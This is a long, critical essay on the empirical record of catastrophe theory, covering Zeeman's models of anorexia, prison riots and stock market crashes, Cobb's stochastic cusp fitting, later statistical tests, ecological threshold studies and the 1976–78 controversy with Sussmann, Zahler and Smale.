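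He thought one strength of the model was that it used psychologically neutral language to make sense of patients' own descriptions, such as "letting go" before gorging and the "knockout" that ends it. In Hodges' Model's *The naïve approach ii* (2024), a former psychiatric nurse finds the anorexia chapter interesting "graphically and conceptually" but "clearly not person-centred". The patients' words suggest abrupt changes, but they don't show how many stable states there are or which controls create them.

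### The survey of 1,000 patients

As evidence for the treatment, Zeeman reports that in a recent survey of 1,000 anorexic patients, only Hevesi's said they had been completely cured. He doesn't say who carried out the survey, how many of the 1,000 were Hevesi's patients, or how long after treatment they answered.

The result looks odd beside *The Outcome of Anorexia Nervosa in the 20th Century* (2002), in which Hans-Christoph Steinhausen combined 119 groups of patients, 5,590 people in all, and found that nearly half of the survivors had recovered. If the other patients in Zeeman's survey were at all similar, some of them should have reported a cure. The survey may have reached mainly people who were still ill, since those who recover tend to leave treatment and patients' groups. Some of Hevesi's patients also called the decisive trance a "moment of rebirth", and people who have had such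 an experience may be more willing than others to describe themselves as completely cured.

Even if Hevesi cured his patients and no other therapist cured any, his success wouldn't confirm the butterfly model, though it would be a good reason to study his therapy. Regular reassurance from a trusted therapist might reduce a patient's anxiety little by little until she ate normally, without any third stable state. Cures are just as likely on this account as on Zeeman's, so they don't favour either. A daily record of each patient's eating and mood could favour the butterfly model if it showed three separate clusters with abrupt moves between them. A patient who improved slowly and steadily under reassurance would count against it.

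Researchers now study parts of the illness that they can measure more directly. A University of Zurich article on eating disorders (UZH News, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which anorexia disturbs gut bacteria and the hormones that regulate hunger, and the resulting inflammatory signals in the brain reinforce the anorexia. Such a loop might produce two stable states, or it might only make recovery slow. Researchers could find out which by measuring how strongly each step affects the next.

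### Hearts, nerves and embryos

Zeeman's biological models were closer to mechanisms. For the heartbeat and the nerve impulse, he looked for equations with a resting state, a threshold that triggers an action, and a return to rest. Heart muscle fibre jumps into contraction and jumps back, but the nerve returns to rest smoothly, so he modelled it with a cusp, which allows a jump in one direction and a smooth return around the cusp point. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had already published equations for the nerve impulse in 1952, based on measured sodium and potassium currents, so there was already a well-tested alternative to Zeeman's nerve model.

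Zeeman and the biologist Jonathan Cooke modeled how an embryo forms somites, the blocks of tissue that appear one after another along its back and later become vertebrae and muscle. They proposed that a front of sudden change sweeps from head to tail, while a clock inside the cells divides its progress into regular steps. A smaller embryo should then have the usual number of somites, each smaller, and Cooke found this in frog embryos he had surgically made smaller. When Tom Elsdale and colleagues briefly heated frog embryos, several normal somites formed before a run of abnormal ones. This suggests that a hidden change in the cells comes some time before the visible one, as Zeeman had predicted.

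Two decades later, Palmeirim and colleagues (1997) provided strong evidence for the clock in *Avian hairy Gene Expression Identifies a Molecular Clock*. They found a gene in chick embryos whose activity rises and falls every 90 minutes, the time one pair of somites takes to form. The clock was an addition to catastrophe theory, which doesn't cover jumps between repeating cycles. The claim that each cell jumps between two stable states as the front passes did come from the theory, but none of these three results establishes it, because a steep but continuous response in the cells could also produce a front.

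## Fitting a cusp to data, from a prison disturbance to modern tests

Unlike most of Zeeman's behavioural models, his model of prison riots had scales on its axes, so measurements could be plotted on it. Gartree, a high-security prison in Leicestershire, had a series of disturbances in 1972 that ended in a riot in November. Zeeman, C. S. Hall, P. J. Harrison, G. H. Marriage and P. H. Shapland fitted a cusp to the prison's records for that year. They published the study twice, and the London Mathematical Society's *Sir Christopher Zeeman Archive* dates the version for criminologists, *A model for prison disturbances*, to July 1977.

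### Tension and alienation at Gartree

In the Gartree model, the state variable is disorder, the normal factor is tension and the splitting factor is alienation. When alienation is low, disorder should rise and fall smoothly with tension. When it is high, the prison should stay quiet as tension rises, then suddenly become disorderly, and stay that way even after tension has fallen below the level at which the disorder began.

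Nobody can measure tension or alienation directly, so the researchers used proxies. According to Rosser, they added up sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits to represent tension, and added punishment to segregation to represent alienation. They plotted the points and took the scatter to show two cusp surfaces.

Critics called the variables arbitrary and spurious and the statistical method improper, and Rosser thinks most of this criticism is valid. One problem is that the tension measure adds up different kinds of events. Suppose one week has 30 sick reports, 10 applications and 5 welfare visits, and another has 15, 15 and 20. The totals are 45 and 50, so the second week looks tenser. If a sick report counts double, the totals are 75 and 65, and the first week looks tenser. The order of the points along the tension axis therefore depends on the weights, which no theory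 of prisons determines.

The alienation score has a worse problem. Governors punish and segregate prisoners after trouble, so a disturbance would raise the score, yet the model treats alienation as a cause of disturbances. A stricter governor would also raise the score, even if the prisoners felt no different. The tension score would rise in an influenza outbreak, and it might fall among prisoners so disaffected that they had stopped asking to see the governor.

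You need at least four numbers to place a cusp on a plane: two for the position of its tip, one for the direction it points in, and one for how quickly it widens. Two cusps therefore need at least eight. A single prison has few serious disturbances in a year, and someone who draws the curves after seeing when they happened can place the boundaries to fit them. A much better test would have been to draw the curves from the first half of the year's records and use them to predict the second half, or to try them on another prison.

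### Whether a surface can be fitted to anything

Sussmann and Zahler object that some surface will fit any set of points. Rosser further replies that people who distrust econometric estimates this deeply usually distrust linear ones too, so the objection isn't specific to catastrophe theory.

The objection is correct if the modeller can choose any surface. A polynomial with 20 adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through 20 points at different positions. But a cusp with six coefficients will miss most of 200 points unless they lie in a suitable pattern, so data can count against it. The modeller can also test whether the cusp fits better than another surface with about as many coefficients.

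Sussmann and Zahler's criticism of extrapolation was better founded. If a prison's records cover only calm weeks, they contain no observations on the upper sheet of the surface, so a good fit to the lower sheet provides very little evidence about whether the upper one exists.

Comparing two surfaces fairly requires knowing how probable each observation is under each one. Zeeman's cusp does not provide these probabilities, because in his model the state can rest only on the surface itself, and real measurements never fall exactly on it.

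### Cobb's probability density

In *Stochastic catastrophe models and multimodal distributions*, Cobb (1978) pointed out that nearly all applied catastrophe models were deterministic. He and his colleagues developed a version that includes chance. Rosser finds it striking that few of the critics who say catastrophe theory can't be used empirically seem to know this work. That is a fair complaint about later critics, but Sussmann and Zahler could hardly have taken account of Cobb's paper, which came out in the same volume of *Behavioral Science* as their critique.

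Cobb's version adds small random pushes to the usual downhill motion. Let p(x) be the probability density, which says how often the system is found near each value of x. The downhill motion carries probability along at a rate −pV′, where V′ is the slope of V, and the random pushes carry it away from crowded values at a rate −(σ²/2)p′, where σ is the strength of the pushes. After a long time with fixed controls the two flows cancel, which gives p′/p = −2V′/σ². The solution is p proportional to exp(−2V/σ²). In units where σ² = 2, the cusp potential gives

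p(x) ∝ exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4)

This density peaks at the hollows of V and dips at the ridge between them, so a researcher can look for two stable states by looking for two peaks.

The peaks are faint unless b is fairly large. When a = 0, they are at x = √b and x = −√b, and they are exp(b²/4) times as high as the trough. The table shows this ratio for three values of b, along with how many of 100 observations should fall within 0.2 of the trough and within 0.2 of each peak.

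| b | Height of peaks relative to trough | Observations near trough | Observations near each peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 5 | 14 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 2 | 17 |

With b = 3, the two peaks are easy to see in a histogram of 100 observations. With b = 1, the expected difference between trough and peak is three observations, and chance alone typically moves each count by about that much. Comparing only these counts would take more than 900 observations before the expected difference reached twice its chance variation. A fit that uses every observation needs fewer, but still a lot. *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences* (Cernevicius, 2022), a student thesis from Groningen, cites simulations by Pascal Hartelman in which it took hundreds of observations to recover the coefficients reliably, and the estimates were biased even then.

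Nobody observes x, a and b directly, so the researcher assumes that each is a straight-line function of something measured. At Gartree, a might be a₀ + a₁ × tension and b might be b₀ + b₁ × alienation, with two more coefficients to convert the disorder score into x. A computer then searches for the six coefficients that make the observations most probable. The usual tool is free software that Grasman and colleagues published in 2009. In Cernevicius's simulations, the search sometimes ended on badly wrong coefficients, even with a large sample and a starting guess close to the true values.

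Fischer and Jammernegg published one of the few economic applications in 1986. Rosser reports that they applied Cobb's method to American unemployment and expected inflation from June 1957 to June 1983, and found a cusp point at about 7% for each. On their account, the economy jumped to the upper sheet in 1973–74, came down, jumped again at the end of 1977, and after 1980 returned gradually by going around the cusp point. This claim is more definite than anything in Zeeman's war model because it includes dates and percentages. But the density describes where a system ends up after a long time under fixed controls, and neither unemployment nor expected inflation stayed fixed. Successive observations of one economy also depend heavily on each other, so 26 years of data with two upward jumps contain far less information than the same number of independent observations would.

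### The cusp against a line and a logistic curve

Researchers now usually ask whether the cusp fits the data better than simpler models. At first they compared it with a straight line, which is too easy to beat. Cernevicius says the cusp will almost always fit better than a line if the data contain any steep rise. A better comparison is the *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that represents a continuous response and can be made as steep as one likes.

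The comparison has to allow for the number of coefficients, because extra coefficients improve almost any fit. A common measure is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of coefficients minus twice the logarithm of the probability the fitted model gives to the data. Lower values are better, and a gap of 2 points is usually read as odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the lower-scoring model.

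Cernevicius tried this on 100 observations that he had simulated from a cusp, with both controls starting between −2 and 2.

| Model | Coefficients | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 262.0 |
| Logistic curve | 5 | 264.7 |
| Cusp | 6 | 231.1 |

The cusp scores 31 points better, which corresponds to odds of about 5 million to 1 in its favor. This shows that the method can find a cusp when one is present. The test was not especially hard, though he describes the data as deliberately very noisy. At b = 2 and a = 0, his noise level leaves the peaks of the long-run distribution about seven times as high as the trough.

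When each person is measured only once, the main evidence for a cusp over a logistic curve is that outcomes form two clusters at the same values of the controls. A hidden difference between people can produce the same pattern. Suppose half the pupils in a school have been taught a method for solving a kind of problem, and the researcher doesn't know which half. The pupils' test scores will form two clusters however many hours they have practised. A cusp could easily fit these scores better than both the line and the logistic curve, even though no pupil has jumped between clusters and none is about to. To rule this out, the researcher has to compare the cusp with a model that has two fixed groups, or measure the same pupils repeatedly.

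The standard software is suitable only for one observation per person, which makes it difficult to follow people over time. According to Cernevicius, some researchers have used it on time series anyway, and the fit usually fails to converge properly. He mentions newer methods that let each person switch between two regimes over time, but they reproduce only the basic features of a cusp.

He also lists published applications to student cheating, the Polish housing market, aggressive driving, grip strength and absence among firefighters, and complains that social science papers tend to have some of the same faults: samples that are too small, variables put together ad hoc, comparison of the cusp only with a linear model, or a preference for the cusp based on a difference of a few AIC points. Most conclude that the cusp fits, without predicting anything. This is a student's assessment, with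 no count of how many papers have each fault, but the complaint about ad hoc variables would apply just as well to Gartree.

A related problem affects a recent proposal by Gonzales Martinez (2025), *A Novel Nonlinear Fertility Catastrophe Model Based on Thom's Differential Equations*, which uses Cobb's density for the number of pregnancies in a population. Education and contraception affect the normal factor, while shocks such as violence and deprivation affect the splitting factor. He illustrates the model with simulated teenagers. He treats statistically significant coefficients linking the shocks to b as evidence of catastrophic fertility events, but they show only that b varies with the shocks. If b varied between −3 and −1, the coefficients could be highly significant and the density would still have a single peak for everyone in the data. The test should be whether b is positive and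 a is close enough to zero for a good number of those people.

### Regression on random numbers

The psychologist Stephen Guastello applied catastrophe models to drug addiction, work performance and academic performance, using a different method based on ordinary regression. In a survey of the field, he traces the early use of nonlinear dynamics in psychology to catastrophe theory and says it waned in the later 1980s. By then he had published several of these regression studies.

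His method requires measuring each person twice. In the cusp model, x changes at the rate a + bx − x³, so he regressed the change between the two measurements on the cube and square of the first score, the product of b and the first score, and a. He then compared the result with two linear models, one predicting the change from a and b alone, and the other predicting the second score from the first score, a and b.

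In 1992, Ralph Alexander and colleagues attacked the method in *An Examination of Least-Squares Regression Modeling of Catastrophe Theory*. Cernevicius summarises their result as showing that it could not tell catastrophe data from random data. To see why, suppose the two scores are random numbers from the same bell curve, independent of each other and of the controls. The change is the second score minus the first, so half of its variance comes from the first score. The cube of the first score has a correlation of 0.77 with the score itself, so it accounts for 60% of that half. The cusp equation therefore "explains" about 30% of the variance in the change. Both linear models explain nothing, apart from chance, because the second score is unpredictable. A comparison of explained variance would therefore favour the cusp even though the data contain no pattern.

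Guastello defended his approach the same year in *Clash of the Paradigms*. A careful user can reduce the danger by requiring the terms with a and b to contribute, not just the cube. But the term with b gives less protection than it seems to. Many psychological scores run from 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and if b is always positive, the product of b and the first score largely follows the first score. The product will look significant in random data for the same reason the cube does. Adding the plain first score to the regression would remove much of this problem.

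Terence Oliva and colleagues introduced a rival method, GEMCAT, in 1987. It searches for coefficients that bring the observations as close as possible to satisfying x³ − bx − a = 0. But the ridge satisfies this equation just as well as the hollows. With b = 3 and a = 0, an observation at x = 0 would count as a perfect fit, although that is where the system is least likely to be under the cusp model. Cernevicius says that Guastello's regression has the same weakness. Rosser reports that Guastello criticised GEMCAT for having so many coefficients that it was prone to finding cusps that weren't there.

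### Rescaling the measurement

Cobb's method distinguishes hollows from ridges, but its result can depend on the units. In *Transformation* (2005), Wagenmakers and colleagues pointed out that smoothly relabelling the measurement can change the fitted catastrophe. This is a serious problem because, under the theory's main theorem, two systems are the same if one can be smoothly relabelled into the other.

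Suppose people are timed on a puzzle, and half take around 1 minute while the other half take around 20. Within each group, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The density of the logarithm then has two equally high peaks, each about 1.6 times as high as the trough between them, but the density of the time in minutes has only one peak, at roughly 0.4 minutes, and a long tail. The slow group has no peak of its own there because its members are spread over a much wider range of minutes. Both densities describe the same people, and catastrophe theory provides no way to decide which is correct.

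This doesn't matter much for a steel beam, because an engineer finds the stable states from the forces without counting peaks. It matters more for a psychologist who has only the measurements, especially when the state variable is a questionnaire score whose spacing someone chose for convenience.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also found a way to count peaks that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If a relabelling stretches part of the scale by some factor, the density of observations there falls by that factor, while the random pushes grow by the same factor. Multiplying the density by the strength of the noise at each point therefore gives a product that stretching doesn't alter, and the peaks are counted in that product. Cobb's original version is the special case in which the noise is equally strong everywhere. Researchers estimate the product from how often the system crosses each level.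 This requires a time series, so the method can't be used on a survey in which each person answered once.

### Experiments on hysteresis

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by changing a control variable themselves. In *Stagewise Cognitive Development*, van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) used catastrophe theory to develop a common set of criteria for testing Jean Piaget's claim that children's thinking develops in sudden stages. Psychologists had previously studied sudden change with several separate methods, each of which turned out to correspond to one of the criteria. These criteria are only a guide to where a cusp might be found, as Cernevicius says of a similar list. Hysteresis is the most useful of them because neither a logistic curve nor a mixture of two fixed groups produces it.

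Gilles Dutilh and colleagues looked for hysteresis in *A Phase Transition Model for the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Response Time Experiments* (2011). In most theories, people who have to answer quickly give up accuracy for speed gradually. Dutilh and colleagues proposed that people switch between two separate modes, guessing and responding to the stimulus. In an older theory, people also had two modes but picked one at random on each trial. Unlike the older theory, the new model predicts hysteresis, meaning that the point at which people switch depends on the direction of change. The experimenters gradually shifted the reward from accuracy to speed and back, and found that people did switch at different points in the two directions. In a second experiment, they asked people to respond in a way halfway between guessing and accuracy, and the response times formed two clusters. The experiments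 are good evidence against both rival theories because the researchers had worked out beforehand what each theory predicted.

The clearest numbers come from a vision experiment that Derek Fender and Béla Julesz published in 1967, before catastrophe theory had a name. In *Extension of Panum's Fusional Area in Binocularly Stabilized Vision*, they showed each eye a separate pattern of random dots and used contact lenses to keep the images fixed on the retinas, so that eye movements couldn't compensate. The viewer saw a single picture in depth once the two patterns were within about 6 minutes of arc (a tenth of a degree) of each other. When the experimenters slowly pulled the patterns apart, the picture held together until the separation reached about 2 degrees, 20 times as far. After the picture broke up, they had to bring the patterns back to within about 6 minutes of arc before it fused again.

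The gap between the two limits is far too large to be measurement error, and the control is an angle, so it needs no proxy. The gap isn't evidence for a cusp, though, because Fender and Julesz varied only the separation, and two folds would produce the same loop. The visual system may also gradually adjust how it matches the two images as they move apart. The threshold would then shift during the experiment, and the loop would overstate how wide the region with two stable states would be without this adaptation.

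### The search for thresholds in ecosystems

Ecologists have more data on thresholds than almost anyone else, because they have run thousands of experiments that warm, fertilise or otherwise disturb natural communities. Thresholds also matter for policy, because if an ecosystem collapses above a certain level of pollution, regulators want to know that level.

Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for such levels in *Thresholds for Ecological Responses to Global Change Do Not Emerge from Empirical Data* (2020). They combined 36 meta-analyses, each a summary of many experiments, covering more than 4,600 measured effects. If thresholds were common, effects should become disproportionately larger and more variable once the pressure passed some level. They rarely found this, either within a meta-analysis or across all of them. The size and variability of effects mostly just increased with the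 pressure. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that ecologists should stop expecting to define thresholds as a general way of managing nature.

The result is strong evidence against a universal safe limit that could be identified from pooled data, but much weaker evidence against thresholds in individual ecosystems. One reason is that in the paper's simulations, small amounts of variation in the response were enough to hide a threshold built into the data. Because the method usually misses thresholds that exist, it can't show that they are rare. Pooling makes this worse, since lakes and grasslands with thresholds at different levels will produce a smooth average. Many experiments are also short compared with the decades a forest takes to change, and may end before a slow collapse becomes noticeable.

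Rebecca Spake and colleagues, in *Detecting Thresholds of Ecological Change in the Anthropocene* (2022), describe considerable debate among ecologists about whether ecological thresholds exist, what causes them and how far one can generalise about them. Some of this disagreement may be unnecessary. *Cusps and butterflies* observes that ecologists usually treat smooth threshold-like shifts and sudden jumps as alternatives, although a single model can contain one, two or three stable points. A smooth response in one bay is therefore compatible with a jump in the next, provided someone can identify the splitting factor and show that it differs between the two bays.

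A detailed study of one ecosystem can find a shift that a pooled analysis would miss. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added large predatory fish to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, while monitoring a neighbouring lake that they left alone. The food web shifted to a different state, and statistical warning signs expected from critical slowing down appeared more than a year before the shift was complete. Comparison with the untreated lake makes weather an unlikely cause. But recovery also slows before steep continuous changes, and the team only added predators. To find out whether the lake had two stable states, they would have had to remove the predators and see whether the old food web returned at the same density of fish at which it had been lost.

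## The stock market model and its critics

Stock exchanges record every trade, so researchers could eventually test Zeeman's model of market crashes on far more data than one prison or one lake supplies. Zeeman published the model in 1974 in *On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges*, and Rosser calls it the earliest published application of catastrophe theory to economics. The model has two kinds of trader. *Fundamentalists* know a share's true value, and they buy when the price is below it and sell when the price is above it. *Chartists* follow the trend, buying as the price rises and selling as it falls.

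The state variable, J, is the rate at which share prices are rising or falling. A crash in this model is a jump from rising prices to falling ones, rather than a jump in the price itself. In Rosser's account, the normal factor is the fundamentalists' excess demand, F, the amount of stock they want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. The splitting factor, C, is the chartists' excess demand. The cusp equation is J³ − CJ − F = 0.

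Taken literally, this definition of C conflicts with the model when prices fall. Chartists then sell, so their excess demand is negative, but the cusp has two stable states only where C is positive. Zeeman avoided the problem in his 1976 article, where he suggested that the splitting factor might be related to how much stock speculators hold compared with long-term investors. That version also fits the algebra better. If J changes at the rate F + CJ − J³, the term CJ represents chartists pushing prices further in the direction they are already going, and C measures how hard they push. The term −J³ keeps the rise or fall from accelerating for ever.

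### A boom, a crash and a slow recovery

As in other catastrophe models, J adjusts quickly to the controls, but here price movements also slowly change the controls. The table shows one cycle, with numbers chosen only for illustration.

| Stage | F | C | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 0.5 | −1 | 0.42 |
| Boom | 0.5 | 3 | 1.81 |
| Last moment before the crash | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Just after the crash | −2 | 3 | −2 |
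| Speculators have left | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Recovery | 0.5 | −1 | 0.42 |

In the calm market, prices rise slowly. The rise attracts speculators, C goes up, and prices rise faster. Eventually shares cost more than the fundamentalists think they are worth, so the fundamentalists start selling and F falls. Prices keep rising because the chartists are still buying, until F reaches −2. The upper stable state then disappears, and the market drops to the lower one.

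Falling prices discourage speculation, so C declines. Eventually shares become cheap enough for long-term investors to return, and F rises again. By then C is negative and the surface has only one sheet, so J climbs smoothly from −1 to 0.42. The model has no upward crash because speculators leave before long-term investors return. If F reached 2 while C was still at 3, the market would jump upwards.

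The absence of an upward crash thus depends on the order in which the two groups react, and the cusp surface doesn't determine that order. *Catastrophe theory and technical analysis applied to a Cal Tech experiment* describes how Pruden later extended the model to allow "buying stampedes" as well as "selling panics". A modeller who is free to choose the path can produce an upward crash or rule one out with the same surface.

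Zeeman also wrote that crashes are more severe when speculators hold a larger share of the market. The formula gives the same result, since the crash lowers J by 3 at C = 3 and by 6 at C = 12. But under the delay rule, the fundamentalist selling needed to start the crash also rises, from 2 to 16, so a market with more speculators is much harder to crash. This is an odd implication for speculative markets, and Zeeman's article doesn't mention it.

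### The charge of irrationality

Zahler and Sussmann attacked the model in *Claims and accomplishments of applied catastrophe theory*, published in *Nature* in 1977. According to Rosser, they called it "unscientific" because the chartists would not have rational expectations. Rosser is defending the theory and quotes only that one word of their argument, so his summary may make it sound cruder than it was.

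People have *rational expectations* if their forecasts match the best prediction that economic theory can make from the available information. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, traces the idea to a 1961 paper by John Muth and explains how it leads to the efficient market hypothesis. If traders know that a share will rise by 1% a month for a year, they will buy it now and push the price up at once, so the slow rise never happens. In an efficient market, prices therefore move only when unexpected news arrives. Milton Friedman had already argued in 1953 that irrational speculators would lose money to rational ones and drop out of the market.

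This argument rules out predictable rises like Zeeman's boom. Rosser calls the objection "silly", which seems too harsh, since he also says that financial economists in 1977 were especially attached to models in which all traders were rational and alike. But the argument shows only that trend-following would be a mistake in a market of well-informed people with unlimited money. Whether actual traders follow trends is an empirical question, and assuming that they do doesn't make a model unscientific.

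Weintraub (1983) made a more precise criticism in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange*. He showed that the model was equivalent to a standard economic one in which feedback from price movements amplifies them, and concluded that Zeeman's result rested on an implicit assumption of irrational behaviour. He was right about the equivalence, and the feedback enters through the term CJ. An economist could therefore have got the same instability without Thom's theorem.

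Rosser reports two further points from Weintraub. Weintraub said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that traders expect tomorrow's price to depend on past prices. He also said chartists would need an upward-sloping demand curve, wanting more of a share the more it cost, and the economist George Stigler had argued in 1948 that no real good had ever had one. Rosser answers the second point well. A chartist who sees a share go from 100 to 110 now expects 120, so he wants more shares than before at any given price. His whole demand curve has shifted, but it can still slope downward.

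### October 1987 and the noise traders

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones average fell by 22%. If prices reflect only news about the value of companies, some news that day must have cut the value of American business by about a fifth, but nobody could identify it. Barunik and Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, list computerised trading, overvaluation, a shortage of buyers and market psychology among the suggested causes, and note that there is still no consensus.

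Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, in which large funds limited their losses by selling automatically as prices fell. These funds were following the trend, but they need not have believed it would continue, so the feedback in Zeeman's model doesn't require traders with foolish expectations.

Economists had begun to change their minds a year earlier, when Fischer Black suggested in his presidential address to the American Finance Association that many people are *noise traders*, who trade on meaningless fluctuations as if they were information. Rosser says the idea became respectable only then, and much more so after the crash. In the late 1980s, Jeffrey Frankel and Kenneth Froot found from surveys that currency forecasters tended to extrapolate recent movements over a few weeks but to expect a reversal over several months. This evidence was about currencies rather than shares,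 but it was the sort Weintraub had said didn't exist.

Models that mix different types of trader are now common. Hommes lists Zeeman's among the early ones, and Chiarella and colleagues (2002) name it as a forerunner of their own. In the models that Hommes developed with William Brock, people switch between forecasting methods according to recent profits. If the profits of two methods differ by 1, the share of people using the more profitable one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)), where β measures how readily people switch. This share is half when β = 0 and 95% when β = 3. In the market version, more traders follow trends while doing so is profitable, which gives a reason for Zeeman's assumption that speculation grows during a boom.

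Their simpler model, of farmers who must guess next season's price, is also a reply to Friedman. A farmer can pay for a perfect forecast or assume for free that the price will stay the same. The perfect forecast earns extra profit in proportion to the square of the price change, so when prices are steady it earns nothing extra and still costs money. Most farmers then choose the free guess, and if supply responds strongly to expected prices, their guesses make the market unstable. Large price swings make the perfect forecast worth buying again. Farmers who use the free guess never disappear, because they do better when prices are steady.

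Still, the crash of 1987 was not a success for the cusp model. On the upper sheet at C = 3, J is never below 1, so prices should rise right up to the crash. Rosser notes that the market actually peaked in August and drifted down for weeks before it plunged. In 1997 he extended the model to cover this "period of distress" by using a butterfly catastrophe, which can have a third stable state. The extension is reasonable, but he made it after the event, and a model is hard to disprove if its users can add a sheet whenever prices behave unexpectedly.

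Critics can also fairly object to the choice of state variable, as Rosser concedes. The model has no stated time scale for J, which could be the change over a day, a month or a year. If J is the daily change, the market should have stayed on the lower sheet until the slow variables moved, but the S&P 500 index rose 5% the day after the crash and 9% the day after that. If J is an average over months, a one-day collapse is too brief to be a move to a new stable state.

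The model also can't predict when a crash will come, because F and C have no units. This isn't entirely Zeeman's fault, since if he had published a reliable date, traders would have sold before it and made it wrong. But his prediction that crashes get more severe as speculators hold more of the market can't be tested without measuring their share, and he doesn't explain in his article how to do that.

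Zahler and Sussmann could therefore be right about Zeeman's method and wrong about this case. Zeeman's observation that traders speak of bull and bear markets is poor evidence for two stable states. But the idea that trend-followers can destabilise a market turned out to be a good one, and the critics rejected it on the basis of an economic theory that was then near the height of its popularity.

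### Fitting the cusp to 27 years of prices

Barunik and Kukacka made the most thorough attempt to test the model, using the S&P 500 over 6,739 trading days from 24 February 1984 to 17 November 2010. In 2009, Barunik and Miloslav Vosvrda had fitted the cusp to two crashes, but only over short periods, because Cobb's method assumes that the random pushes are equally strong throughout. In stock markets their strength varies, and quiet and wild weeks come in clusters.

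To correct for this, Barunik and Kukacka squared the index's movement in every five-minute interval of a day, added up the squares, and took the square root. They then divided the day's return by this *realised volatility*, a measure of how turbulent the day was. In simulations, estimates of a coefficient whose true value was −1 averaged −1.02 with the correction and −7.1 without it. But in the simulations they divided by the exact volatility, which is unknown for a real market.

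The correction also removes much of what distinguishes a crash from an ordinary day, because it divides each day's return by that day's own volatility before the cusp is fitted. The fall of 19 October 1987 was more than 19 standard deviations from an average day before the correction, but afterward no day in the whole sample is as many as four.

The measure for the fundamentalists was the trading volume in shares that rose that day divided by the volume in shares that fell. The measure for the chartists was the ratio of put options (bets on a fall) to call options (bets on a rise). The daily change in total volume could affect both factors.

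Neither proxy is convincing. On a day when the index rises, most trading is usually in shares that have risen, so the first proxy largely restates the day's return. It would predict returns well even if fundamentalists didn't exist. The second measures the balance of bets rather than the amount of speculation, since ten puts and ten calls give the same ratio as a million of each.

The next table compares the cusp with a straight line and a logistic curve by the Bayesian information criterion, which resembles the AIC but penalises extra coefficients more heavily. Lower values are better. In the version of the cusp in the table, each group's proxy affects only its own factor.

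| Data | Straight line | Logistic curve | Cusp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–2010, corrected | 15,300 | 11,900 | 9,500 |
| 1984–2010, uncorrected | 15,700 | 11,400 | 16,400 |
| Half a year around the 1987 crash, corrected | 441 | 252 | 220 |
| Half a year around the 2008 crash, corrected | 395 | 224 | 246 |

The cusp model fits the full period clearly better than the logistic curve, provided the returns are corrected. Barunik and Kukacka take this as strong evidence that the cusp describes the market better, but the coefficients cast doubt on this. The fitted splitting factor is about −1.4 on an average day. If the controls enter in the units the paper describes, it stays below zero on all 6,739 days. The fitted surface then has no jumps, so crashes can't explain its better fit.

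The computer also seems not to have found the best coefficients. Barunik and Kukacka fitted a second, more flexible cusp in which both proxies could affect both factors. Because this version includes the simpler one as a special case, its best fit must be at least as good. Yet they report a worse fit for it and treat the simpler model's higher score as an improvement.

For 1987, the cusp fits better than the logistic curve by about 30 points, and they conclude that forces inside the market caused the crash. For 2008, it fits no better than the logistic curve, even in the flexible version, which scores 225. They suggest that the collapse of house prices, outside the stock market, caused that crash. This may be true, but a better fit can't identify a cause, and they offer no way to tell beforehand which crashes the model should cover.

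They also refitted the model to half-year periods, each starting a month after the last. The cusp did better than the logistic curve until about 2003, matched it until about 2009, and then regained a small lead. A separate test found two peaks in the returns in some of these periods but not in most. The put/call ratio had a detectable effect on the splitting factor only until 1996, with a few exceptions later, so for about seven years the cusp fitted better even though its measure of speculation contributed almost nothing. The years when the cusp had no advantage included a long boom followed by four of the six largest one-day falls in the sample, the sequence Zeeman built the model to explain.

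## The controversy of 1976 to 1978 and its aftermath

Most economists had ignored catastrophe theory for over twenty years when Barunik and Kukacka fitted its cusp model to stock prices. The dispute that ruined the theory's reputation lasted only from the summer of 1976 to the end of 1978.

A few mathematicians had doubts before 1976. In 1973 Guckenheimer objected to using time as a control variable, but hardly anyone outside mathematics had heard of the theory then. It reached a wider public in 1976, when *Newsweek* covered it in January and Zeeman's *Scientific American* article came out in April. In June, the structural engineer James Croll of University College London published *Is Catastrophe Theory Dangerous?* in *New Scientist*. Some of the theory's most secure examples came from buckling, a structural engineering problem, so a sceptic from that field was hard to dismiss.

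Later that year, Sussmann presented his preliminary study to a meeting of philosophers of science. He gave the critics an explicit standard, that a model should make claims that could turn out to be wrong, but few working scientists read such proceedings. Many more read *Science*, where the journalist Gina Kolata published *Catastrophe Theory: The Emperor Has No Clothes* in April 1977. She had interviewed mathematicians about the applications and reported that some of them thought little of the work, which a psychologist or an economist could hardly have learned from Zeeman's articles.

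In October 1977, Zahler and Sussmann's *Nature* review compared what the theory's users had claimed with what they had achieved in biology, economics and politics. The following year, Sussmann and Zahler published a detailed 100-page critique of the models in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Szpiro calls it "devastating". They also published a seven-page version in *Behavioral Science*, where people building such models would see it.

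Some of their complaints are less convincing now. Rosser, for example, thinks it was petty of them to object that important papers had first appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. He is probably right, since the Gartree study was published in an established psychology journal and was still one of the weakest applications.

### Smale's review

The most authoritative critic was Stephen Smale of Berkeley, who had won the 1966 Fields Medal for his work in topology. According to Rosser, he was in close contact with Thom and Zeeman in the early 1970s and encouraged the economist Hal Varian to study catastrophe theory. It was therefore hard to dismiss him as an outsider who didn't understand the mathematics.

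Smale (1978) reviewed Zeeman's collected papers in the November issue of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. He mentioned that an announcement for a lecture by Zeeman at Northwestern University in spring 1977 quoted a description of catastrophe theory as the most important development in mathematics since the invention of calculus. Smale judged that the theory had "limited substance, great pretension", and that its advocates had misled mathematicians and the public about its power to solve problems in the sciences. He argued that good models begin with a deep study of the thing being modelled, and that the mathematics comes afterwards.

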